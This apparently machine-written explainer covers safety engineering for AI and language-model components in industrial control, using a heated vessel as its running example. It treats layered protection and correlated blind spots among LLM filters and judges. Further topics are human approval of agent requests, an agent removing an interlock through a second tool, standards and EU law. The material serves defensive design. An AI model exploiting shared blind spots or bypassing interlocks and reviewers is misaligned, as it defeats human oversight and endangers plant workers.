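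The 83 °C calculation also assumes that every command to the heater passes through the check. An agent with a second tool that can load new code into the PLC can remove the interlock without submitting a request for heat. Before relying on the guarantee, engineers have to list every program, account and maintenance laptop that can write to the controller, and either remove that access or apply the same check to it.

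## How much do several layers add to one?

The action check keeps the vessel below 90 °C only while its thermometer, heater and contactor behave as the engineer assumed. Plants therefore add other layers of protection. If a language model requests heat for the vessel, a dangerous request may have to get past six layers, usually in this order:

| Layer | On the vessel | What could defeat it along with another layer |
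|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | "Never request heat at 83 °C or above" | A mistake by the model, which also makes the request |
| Text filter | Refuses requests to bypass the trip | Wording that misleads both the model and the filter |
| Action check | Allows heat only below 83 °C | The PLC's thermometer reads low |
| Operator approval | A person confirms the request | The screen displays the same low reading |
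| SIS | Trip cuts the heater at 90 °C | Its thermometer has the same fault as the PLC's |
| Mechanical protection | A spring-loaded valve releases vapour if the liquid boils | A heater stronger than every designer assumed |

### Multiplying failure probabilities

The process industry often uses layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how dependable a safety function has to be. In its simplest form, which Jahanian (2025) gives in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, the frequency of a hazardous event is

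$$w_\text{hazard} = w_\text{initiating} \prod_i p_i,$$

where $w_\text{initiating}$ is how often something starts to go wrong and $p_i$ is the probability that layer *i* fails to stop it.

Suppose the model makes 20 dangerous requests for heat a year, the action check wrongly passes one in 100, and the trip fails on one demand in 100. The vessel then overheats 20 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. If the owner accepts overheating at most once in 1,000 years, the trip may fail on no more than one demand in 200, which requires SIL 2.

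The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent of each other and of the initiating event. The model's instructions don't count as a layer in this example, because the initiating event is a mistake by the model that should follow them. If the initiating event is instead a PLC thermometer that reads low, the action check and an operator who relies on the same reading don't count either, which leaves the SIS and the valve.

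When layers depend on each other, Jahanian recommends a fault tree, which can include the shared part explicitly. He also proposes a method for functions that limit the damage after an accident, such as smoke extraction in a road tunnel. The method divides these functions into independent subsystems and covers every combination of working and failed subsystems. His tunnel case study has ten subsystems and therefore 1,024 combinations.

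### Three filters with a common blind spot

If three filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests, and their errors are independent, all three miss the same request in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of cases. Ten such layers would all fail together once in ten billion cases. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the same figure to illustrate what independence would achieve.

Now suppose that 5% of dangerous requests defeat all three filters, perhaps because nothing like them was in any filter's training data. Each filter still misses 10% overall, so it misses 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, of the remaining requests. Even if the errors on those are independent, the share that gets past all three is

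$$0.05 + 0.95 \times \left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^3 \approx 0.0501,$$

or about 5.0%, fifty times more than before. Testing each filter separately would give the same 10% in both situations. A fourth filter with the same blind spot would lower the total only from 5.01% to 5.00%.

Engineers can look for a shared blind spot by running all the filters on the same dangerous requests and counting the ones that every filter misses. If the true rate of these joint misses is 5%, 59 requests give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Supporting the claim of 0.1% at the same confidence level takes 2,995 requests with no joint miss. Independence is therefore much easier to disprove than to establish. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to validate independent failures to the level that critical systems need, though they think tests can justify modest confidence.

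### Do different models make different mistakes?

Two filters can share a base model, training examples or labelling guidelines, and a gap in any of these affects both. Buying the filters from different companies doesn't rule this out. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

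Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to find models that fail differently. They measured how similar two models' texts were by compressing them together, since similar texts compress better as a pair. Among 38 models, the most different pairs had about half as much agreement on wrong answers, beyond chance, as the most similar pairs. Choosing dissimilar models may therefore help, though some agreement beyond chance remained.

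In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Protective layers usually work differently from a vote because any one of them can block an action, so the relevant figure is how often all 15 models were wrong. This happened on 1.6% of questions, or one in 62. If each model had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, all 15 would have been wrong on only about one question in 33,000.

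These results come from exam questions, and choosing the same wrong answer isn't quite the same as missing the same dangerous command. The most relevant evidence is from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested stacked checks on computer actions. Four language models acted as judges alongside a layer of 174 fixed text patterns. The test set contained 560 actions that the checks should block, such as leaking a password or deleting a database.

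| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed patterns and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

$$n = \frac{\ln P_\text{joint}}{\ln g},$$

where $P_\text{joint}$ is the share that every layer misses and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. The two language models in the table are worth about 1.3 layers, and the mixed pair about two. The three filters with the 5% blind spot are also worth only 1.3.

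The result supports combining different kinds of check, but an added check also has to be good at the task. The patterns missed 53% of a set of cloud and infrastructure actions that they were not written for. Yang found no clear dependence between the patterns' failures and the models' failures, but did not establish that they fail independently. Nobody in the test was trying to get past the checks, and an attacker who knew the patterns could write an action that matches none of them.

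### One thermometer or two

Suppose the vessel's PLC thermometer reads 8 °C low and the model requests heat at every opportunity. With only the action check, the temperature peaks at 97 °C, as calculated earlier.

| SIS trip | What happens | Highest temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own accurate thermometer | Cuts the heater at 90 °C; the element adds 0.2 × 20 = 4 °C | 94 °C |
| Shares the PLC's thermometer | The reading never exceeds 89 °C, so the trip doesn't act | 97 °C |

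With its own thermometer, the trip keeps the vessel below its 95 °C limit, but only by 1 °C. If that thermometer could read 1 °C low, no margin is left for a slow contactor. The trip with the shared thermometer is useless in this situation, even if its logic and contactor are perfect.

LOPA can express the difference as a frequency. If the thermometer develops such a fault once in 100 years and a separate trip fails on one demand in 200, the vessel overheats from this cause once in 20,000 years. If the trip shares the thermometer, the vessel overheats once in 100 years, and an engineer who multiplied the probabilities anyway would understate the frequency by a factor of 200.

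Separate thermometers can still fail together, for instance if a technician calibrates both against the same faulty reference. Engineers often account for this with a beta factor, the share of failures that affect all the duplicated parts at once. Ding and colleagues use a conservative 10% for redundant parts in their assessment of a robot's stop system. If the vessel had two trips that each fail on one demand in 100, independence would give a joint failure on one demand in 10,000. A beta factor of 10% gives

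$$0.1 \times 0.01 + (0.9 \times 0.01)^2 \approx 0.0011,$$

or about one in 925, and nearly all of that comes from the common causes. Making each trip's own hardware better would therefore help very little unless the common causes also became rarer.

Layers can also share a wrong assumption. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes an accident in September 2008 at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, when an electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The flow was well above the worst credible case in an earlier risk analysis. On the vessel, the check and the trip are both designed on the assumption that the heater is the original one. With a heater twice as powerful, both layers work as designed, but the liquid can still reach 96 °C, which is above the vessel's limit. The trip doesn't help because the heater is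 already off when the trip opens its contactor at 90 °C.

### An operator's approval

Many designs ask a person to approve important actions. In LOPA, this person counts as a layer with a failure probability like any other. HSE usually assumes one failure in ten for a well-designed system, and recent experiments with AI agents found higher failure rates.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers reviewed requests from an AI agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. In one case, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent's request to send the auditor a file looked harmless, but the agent had filled that file with the raw invoices several steps earlier. Each volunteer judged six unsafe and six harmless requests using one of four screens.

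| What the screen contained | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s |

More information clearly helped, though Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the last screen's advantage over the full log could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, approval would reduce unsafe actions only by a factor of about four. Trained operators who know their plant may do better than unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. But half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and an operator who sees one unsafe request among a thousand harmless ones may pay less attention.

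The vessel can warm by 6.6 °C during a 33-second approval, so the action check has to run again afterwards, just as it does after a slow retry. If the operator sees only the PLC's low reading, they won't find the fault even with more time. Showing a second thermometer's reading on the screen would make the approval more independent of the check, as would a record of the agent's actions that doesn't come from the agent.

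Operators may also have to deal with many alarms at once. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested alarm filtering in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students. One group, using a system that filtered out less important alarms, made significantly fewer errors than the group without it during a flood of alarms, but not in the two quieter scenarios. The researchers made about 30 comparisons between these two groups, so a few significant results could have appeared by chance. The group with filtered alarms also set the cooling less accurately during the flood.

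Sending every action to a person can make human review less effective. In an invented example, a filter escalates every dangerous request to a tired reviewer who catches half of them, so 50% are stopped. If the filter escalates only 80% of them, but the reviewer stays alert enough to catch 90% of those, 72% are stopped. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds the same pattern in a mathematical model of reviewer fatigue, where safety is highest when the system escalates only some actions. That result has not been tested on people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in its response to a US government consultation, also argued for escalating only actions with a high impact or uncertain outcome.

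Counting escalations as successes can also make a filter look better than it is. One of Yang's judges, GPT-5.5, often escalated actions to a human reviewer instead of deciding. It missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if every escalation counts as a success and 9.8% if none does. The true figure depends on the reviewer's decisions, which the test did not include.

People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion, particularly when disagreeing takes work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. If an operator can approve a request with one click but must write a justification to refuse it, the interface design encourages approval.

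Finally, operators who only approve requests may lose the skill they need to judge them. Someone who hasn't heated a batch by hand for two years may not notice that a reading is too low for the time the heater has been on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often over time. A plant could measure operators' judgment more directly by mixing harmless test requests that look dangerous into the normal ones. At ten tests a month, however, an operator would need 30 months without a mistake to show a failure rate below 1%, and their attention may change in that time.

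### What false trips cost

Each added layer can also stop the plant by mistake. If three filters each block 2% of harmless commands and their errors are independent, together they block 5.9%. Similar filters tend to make the same mistakes, so together they would block fewer harmless commands but also add less protection.

Correlated tests can force engineers to block even more. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) calculates this for a series of pre-release tests of AI models, with 100 bad candidates for every good one. Each test passes 30% of bad candidates and fails 5% of good ones. If the tests are independent, requiring a pass in 41 of 80 meets the calculation's 99% target and keeps almost every good candidate. With a correlation of 0.3, meeting the target requires a pass in all 80, which rejects 72% of the good candidates.

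Engineers can reduce false trips by letting several thermometers vote. Suppose each has a 1% chance of missing a real overheating and a 1% chance of causing a false trip in any batch, and all errors are independent. The vessel runs 1,095 batches a year.

| The trip acts when | Real overheating missed | False trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| The only thermometer reads too high | 1% | 11 |
| Either of two reads too high | 0.01% | 22 |
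| Both of two read too high | 2% | 0.1 |
| Any two of three read too high | 0.03% | 0.3 |

The last arrangement needs a third thermometer but is much better than a single thermometer on both counts. A fault shared by all three, such as probes mounted too high in the vessel, would still make it fail.

If each false trip spoils an eight-hour batch, a plant with 22 a year loses more than a week of production. Staff will then be under pressure to bypass the trip, and bypassing it quickly cancels its reliability. A trip that is bypassed 1% of the time, or 88 hours a year, fails on at least one demand in 100 if demands are spread evenly over the year. To stay within the SIL 3 limit, staff would have to keep bypasses under nine hours a year in total. In practice, they may be most likely to bypass a trip when the process is unsettled, which is also when they are most likely to need it.

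A milder layer can make false or unnecessary trips rarer. Bloomfield and Rushby describe nuclear power stations in which a limitation system, placed between normal control and emergency shutdown, brings the plant back within its limits without shutting it down. The safety case depends on the shutdown system, but the limitation system reduces how often the plant has to use it, and each shutdown is expensive and disruptive. The vessel's action check similarly stops the heating, in normal cases, before the trip has to act.

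### When stopping is itself dangerous

On the vessel, a false trip costs money but harms nobody, because switching the heater off is safe. But the walking robot that Ding and colleagues studied in August 2026 falls without power, and it can also fall if it stops too abruptly. If a command to stop arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot normally has to put that foot down before it can stand still.

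This takes time. In the worst case, about 1.1 seconds pass between someone interrupting the light curtain and the robot standing still, and up to a full second of that is the robot's own movement. The standard for placing light curtains gives the minimum distance from the hazard as

$$S = K\,T + C,$$

where *T* is the stopping time, *K* is 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and *C* is an allowance for how far a person can reach in before the curtain reacts. The first term alone comes to 1.8 metres, more than the shorter side of the robot's 3 by 1.5 metre work area. The robot may also be walking towards the person, which increases the distance needed.

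The team tested what happens when the robot loses its wireless connection to the safety controller. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced stop within 1.3 seconds and did not fall. By the same calculation as for other failure-free tests, this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. The team has not yet measured how often false alarms stop the robot, although each of these stops adds a risk of falling.

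There is no figure for this stop to use in LOPA, because the robot's balancing software has no established failure rate. In the conventional emergency stop that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, two contactors cut the power, and engineers can calculate the failure rate of the whole chain, which is about seven dangerous failures in a billion hours. The balancing software also controls normal walking, so if it causes the dangerous movement, the stop depends on the component that has just failed. The external light curtain and safety controller are separate from that software, but they can only send the stop command.

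A fallback for such a robot must keep power, sensors and computing available, complete the current step, slow down without exceeding what the robot can recover from, and then hold its balance for as long as someone is nearby. It must also start while the robot can still stop safely. Ding and colleagues mention a trained monitor that predicts whether this is still possible and triggers the fallback in time, but its prediction is only a probability. Until engineers can certify a fallback, Ding and colleagues propose limiting the walking speed to what the balance controller can handle and treating any fault in its software as a possible fall, with physical protection for people nearby.

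## What do standards, regulators and the law accept?

Ding and colleagues found no certified way to stop their walking robot. Certification means convincing an assessor that a design meets a standard, and as of December 2026, the published functional safety standards contain little that fits a learned component. The most detailed requirements for such components are still drafts. These standards are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them. The main binding rules covered here come from the European Union. Its Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and the high-risk duties in its AI Act apply later.

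Certification bodies use IEC 61508 widely, but it is not harmonised under any EU directive, according to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an article by a functional safety practitioner. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, its product is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Following IEC 61508 gives no such presumption, so the manufacturer has to argue compliance separately.

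### The 2010 edition of IEC 61508

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Its software part grades design techniques by SIL. It lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended for SIL 2, 3 and 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1.

This entry covers only software that uses AI to correct faults while it runs, though people sometimes cite it as a ban on AI in general. A developer can still use such a technique by documenting the reasons and agreeing them with the assessor. The rest of the software part is a bigger obstacle for a neural network, because it calls for a specification, a design derived from it, and code that a reviewer can trace back to both. A reviewer can't trace the weights of a trained network back in this way.

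### Three uses and three classes of AI

ISO and IEC published a joint technical report on the subject in January 2024, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as TR 5469. It describes risks and methods but sets no requirements, so no product can comply with it. The report covers three uses of AI. On the heated vessel, they would look like this:

- AI inside a safety function: a trained network decides when the trip should cut the heater.
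- AI under a conventional safety function: a learned controller runs the heater, and an ordinary trip protects the vessel.
- AI as a design tool: a language model helps engineers write or test the trip's program.

In the first case, an error can remove the protection when the vessel needs it. In the second, it creates a demand on a trip that still works. In the third, it leaves a mistake in fixed code, where a reviewer might find it before the plant starts.

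The report, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review class I technology with the existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for class II, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For class III, nobody knew of a suitable set of methods when the report came out.

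The classes depend on what engineers can demonstrate, so different parts of one system can belong to different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III. A simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer set by hand can be class I. The vessel's frozen controller has only a million possible pairs of readings, so a developer who checked them all would have a good argument for class I or II. A language model that accepts any sentence would very likely be class III.

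A second scale describes how the system uses the technology. The examples in the last column apply it to the vessel.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network orders the trip |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't make such decisions | A network looks for faults in the trip's thermometer |
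| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model drafts the trip's program |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't | A language model drafts a display of the trip's history |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and segregation keeps it from having any effect | A forecasting model runs on an isolated computer |

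At levels A1 to C, class I technology can follow the existing standards, class II must also meet the additional requirements, and class III has no accepted route. At level D, the existing standards suffice for all three classes. The component may keep learning in operation only at level D. At the other levels, training has to end during development, because continued learning moves the behaviour away from what the engineers tested.

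The report's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as the vessel's learned heater controller does. Putting a conventional trip above a language model therefore doesn't automatically move the model into the easier level D. The owner could aim for level D by giving the model no access to the trip and designing the trip for the worst case, where the model requests full heat on every scan. The model's behaviour would then no longer affect how reliable the trip has to be. An assessor might still object that frequent trips wear out the contactor. The report presents its whole classification scheme as an example, so both the owner and the assessor would have room to argue.

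For class II, the report outlines how a developer might assemble evidence. It divides an AI system into three stages: collecting data, learning from it, and producing outputs. The developer names the properties each stage needs, chooses methods to achieve them, and derives acceptance criteria from those methods. For the learned heater controller, the data would have to include levels between 20% and 30%, training would have to produce a safe response to a stuck thermometer, and the outputs would have to arrive on time. The developer has to choose the thresholds and justify them against the risk the plant can tolerate.

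In *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, Ladkin (2022) repeated his view that the draft report rests on a misunderstanding of the problem. He cited work by Ross Anderson's group at Cambridge showing that networks trained on the same data in a different order can behave differently. An assessor who has approved the training data and method therefore still doesn't know how the finished network behaves. The three-stage approach can still be used, but its evidence has to include tests of the exact network that the plant will run.

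### Requirements still in draft

The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements, whereas the report only describes. It is a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard but can contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 covers the same three uses and its requirements apply alongside the applicable functional safety standards, so they will not replace IEC 61508. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. A joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series, according to *New Work Item Proposal*, published by the British standards body BSI.

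Part 3 was still a committee draft in spring 2026. The latest stage listed in the ISO/IEC entry is the close of the comment period on 11 April. A committee draft can still change substantially, and a technical specification needs an approval vote before publication.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. National committees received a draft of the software part for a first vote in February 2025, and IEC registered the final text on 1 June 2026. IEC's catalogue entry for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) shows that the final vote closed on 13 November and still lists the edition as in development. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page. Until then, the 2010 edition remains the one to use.

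The new edition adopts the classes from TR 5469. According to the draft scope of Part 1 in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the standard applies to class I algorithms, and to class II algorithms in combination with TS 22440. It offers no such route for class III. A note adds that the SIL concept can apply to hardware running algorithms of any class. A supplier could therefore have a SIL certificate for the computer that runs a language model, but the certificate would provide no evidence about the model's answers. The final wording may differ, although the list of changes for Part 1 confirms that its scope now includes a clarification on artificial intelligence.

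If IEC publishes the third edition before TS 22440 is finished, the standard will refer developers of class II technology to an incomplete document. They could work from the draft, but they might have to redo their safety case when the text changes.

Two other changes could affect learned components without mentioning them. The software part will contain new requirements for offline support tools, which developers use to produce software but which don't run in the plant. These requirements would presumably cover a language model that drafts code for a trip. IEC also lists new requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change, so a developer who retrains a network may have to repeat every test.

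None of this settles how much evidence is enough. In Gofore's article, Anton Alexeev writes that the third edition makes some provision for non-deterministic algorithms but gives little detail, and that the amount of statistical testing needed is an open question. He would consider the topic ready around the time an AI app can reliably tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. That is one practitioner's opinion, but the colleagues whose views Ladkin reported were just as doubtful about deep networks.

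### The limit on what a control system may claim

IEC 61511 applies the principles of IEC 61508 to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. IEC (2026) still sells the 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment, as the current version of the standard's requirements. The standard focuses on the safety instrumented system (SIS) and doesn't forbid a learned component in the basic control system, but it limits how much risk reduction the plant may claim from the basic control system.

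A plant may claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for a protection layer in the basic control system. Its calculations must therefore assume that the layer fails on at least one demand in ten, however well it performs in practice. To claim a larger factor, the plant has to design the layer to the requirements for a safety instrumented system. The plant may count at most two layers in the basic control system, or only one if a failure of that system starts the incident. In that case, the layer must be sufficiently independent of the part that failed.

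The limit greatly affects an action check that runs on ordinary control hardware. Suppose the model makes five dangerous requests for heat a year, and the owner accepts overheating once in 1,000 years.

| Failure rate claimed for the check | Demands on the trip | Permitted trip failures | Grade needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.05 a year | 1 demand in 50 | SIL 1 |
| 1 in 10, the most that IEC 61511 allows | 0.5 a year | 1 demand in 500 | SIL 2 |

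The engineers may have excellent evidence that the check fails less than once in 100 demands, but they can't use it to justify a cheaper trip. With 20 dangerous requests a year, as in the earlier example, they would still have to assume two demands a year on the trip, so it would no longer qualify as a low-demand function.

The limit seems crude for a check of a few lines of code, but it accounts for risks outside that code. Staff often change ordinary control systems, and the check may share a processor, a network and a thermometer with the functions it supervises.

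### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. CISA published it on 3 December 2025 with Australia's cyber centre as co-author. The FBI and cybersecurity agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom joined in publishing it.

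The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can produce plausible but false information. They don't extend this advice to every learned component. Their list of uses includes small, pre-trained models that run in some modern PLCs and help with tasks such as keeping equipment in a known safe state.

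For active control, the agencies recommend limiting what AI does without a human in the loop, warning that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes control logic, they suggest requiring a person to step in at points set by safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state. The experiments on approval show the limits of this advice, since volunteers with the best screen still approved about a quarter of unsafe requests. The agencies also ask operators to keep practising manual control, and to train staff to check AI outputs against other instruments or their own senses.

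They also want operators to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation, for example when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements. The guidance contains no numbers, so each plant has to choose its own. The vessel's owner might return `HeatRequest` to the fixed batch sequence in any of these cases:

- The level leaves the range from 40% to 90% on which engineers trained the controller.
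- The action check rejects three requests within an hour.
- The two thermometers differ by more than 2 °C.

Ordinary code can test all three. But the fixed sequence has to stay installed and tested, and the operators have to know how to run a batch with it.

CISA and its partners say that adding AI to an existing plant inevitably creates new failure states. They recommend including these states in the plant's functional safety and incident response procedures, with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI system. For the vessel, the procedures would have to cover a model that stops responding, a supplier that withdraws a version and a batch that is half finished when the controller hands over. The agencies also want contracts under which suppliers who find that an AI product can give improper advice tell their customers, and operators can switch AI features off.

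### EU law on machinery and AI

The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces a directive from 2006. It covers new machinery and safety components sold in the EU, and in general it counts something as a machine only if it has at least one moving part. The spray-coating robot in the study by Hofmann and colleagues would qualify. The heated vessel probably wouldn't unless it had a stirrer.

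Annex I of the Regulation lists products that need a stricter assessment than most machines, whose manufacturers may assess conformity alone. Part A includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. An independent body approved by a member state must be involved in assessing these components and machines, even if the manufacturer follows a harmonised standard.

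This entry targets products such as a trained camera system that stops the spray robot when a person approaches. It doesn't apply to a language model that only changes the robot's speed while a conventional light curtain protects people, because the model performs no safety function. A camera network with frozen weights is a difficult case because the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Machine learning produced the network's behaviour, but a network that no longer learns arguably doesn't evolve. A manufacturer who wants to rely on that reading should settle it with the authorities before the sale.

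Further requirements apply to control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy. They must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. The manufacturer must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for one year, so that authorities can check conformity. The Regulation also forbids the machine or an operator from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during the learning phase. A controller can therefore keep learning only within limits set by the manufacturer's risk assessment.

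Owners of older machines can become responsible as well. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine, physically or digitally, takes on the manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial if the original manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. Adding a chat interface that only reads temperatures wouldn't qualify, but adding one that can move a robot in new ways might if the plant then has to install another guard and change the safety control system to match.

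Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, AI in industrial equipment can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first applies if the AI system is a safety component of a product covered by listed EU product laws and those laws require a third-party assessment. The trained camera system would meet both conditions if it falls under Part A. The second applies to AI used as a safety component in the operation of critical infrastructure, including the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. One example in the Act's introduction is a system that monitors water pressure. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and make the systems suitably accurate and robust.

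The EU's 2026 Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure route and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The lawmakers also revisited the overlap between the Act and product laws, so machine builders need to work from the amended text. For a machine that goes on sale in 2027, the Machinery Regulation takes effect first.

### Exclude learned components or admit them with evidence

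Safety engineers who want to keep learned components out of safety functions can argue that each new model version would need years of failure-free testing, that reviewers can't trace its decisions to a rule, and that a conventional trip is often cheap. On the vessel, a learned trip would have to outperform a conventional one that an engineer can check in an afternoon.

The case for admitting learned components is strongest where no simple sensor measures the hazard. A light curtain can't tell a person from a pallet. A trained camera system may be able to, so a robot could stop for people without stopping for every delivery. The background to TS 22440 also includes a practical argument. According to BSI, developers of autonomous vehicles and mobile robots have started to use AI in safety-critical systems, but the general functional safety standards don't fully cover it. If the standards keep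 excluding AI, companies will either do without it or use it without common rules.

The two camps disagree more about trained perception than about language models. TR 5469 has no accepted methods for class III, the draft of IEC 61508 provides no route for it, and the agencies advise against using language models for safety decisions. The unresolved dispute is over class II, where the draft standards require additional evidence and the Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessment. Neither requirement makes the evidence easier to get. An independent body assessing a neural network that processes camera images has the same difficulty with rare situations and correlated images as the developer.

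For the spray robot, a cautious design could keep the light curtain and add a camera system that can only stop the robot. The plant would claim no risk reduction for the camera, so if it missed a person, the robot would still be as safe as it was before. TR 5469 allows this at level C, which includes AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure isn't critical. But the plant wouldn't get the extra production it hoped for, because the robot would still stop for every pallet. To let the camera override the light curtain, the manufacturer would need the full evidence for a safety function.
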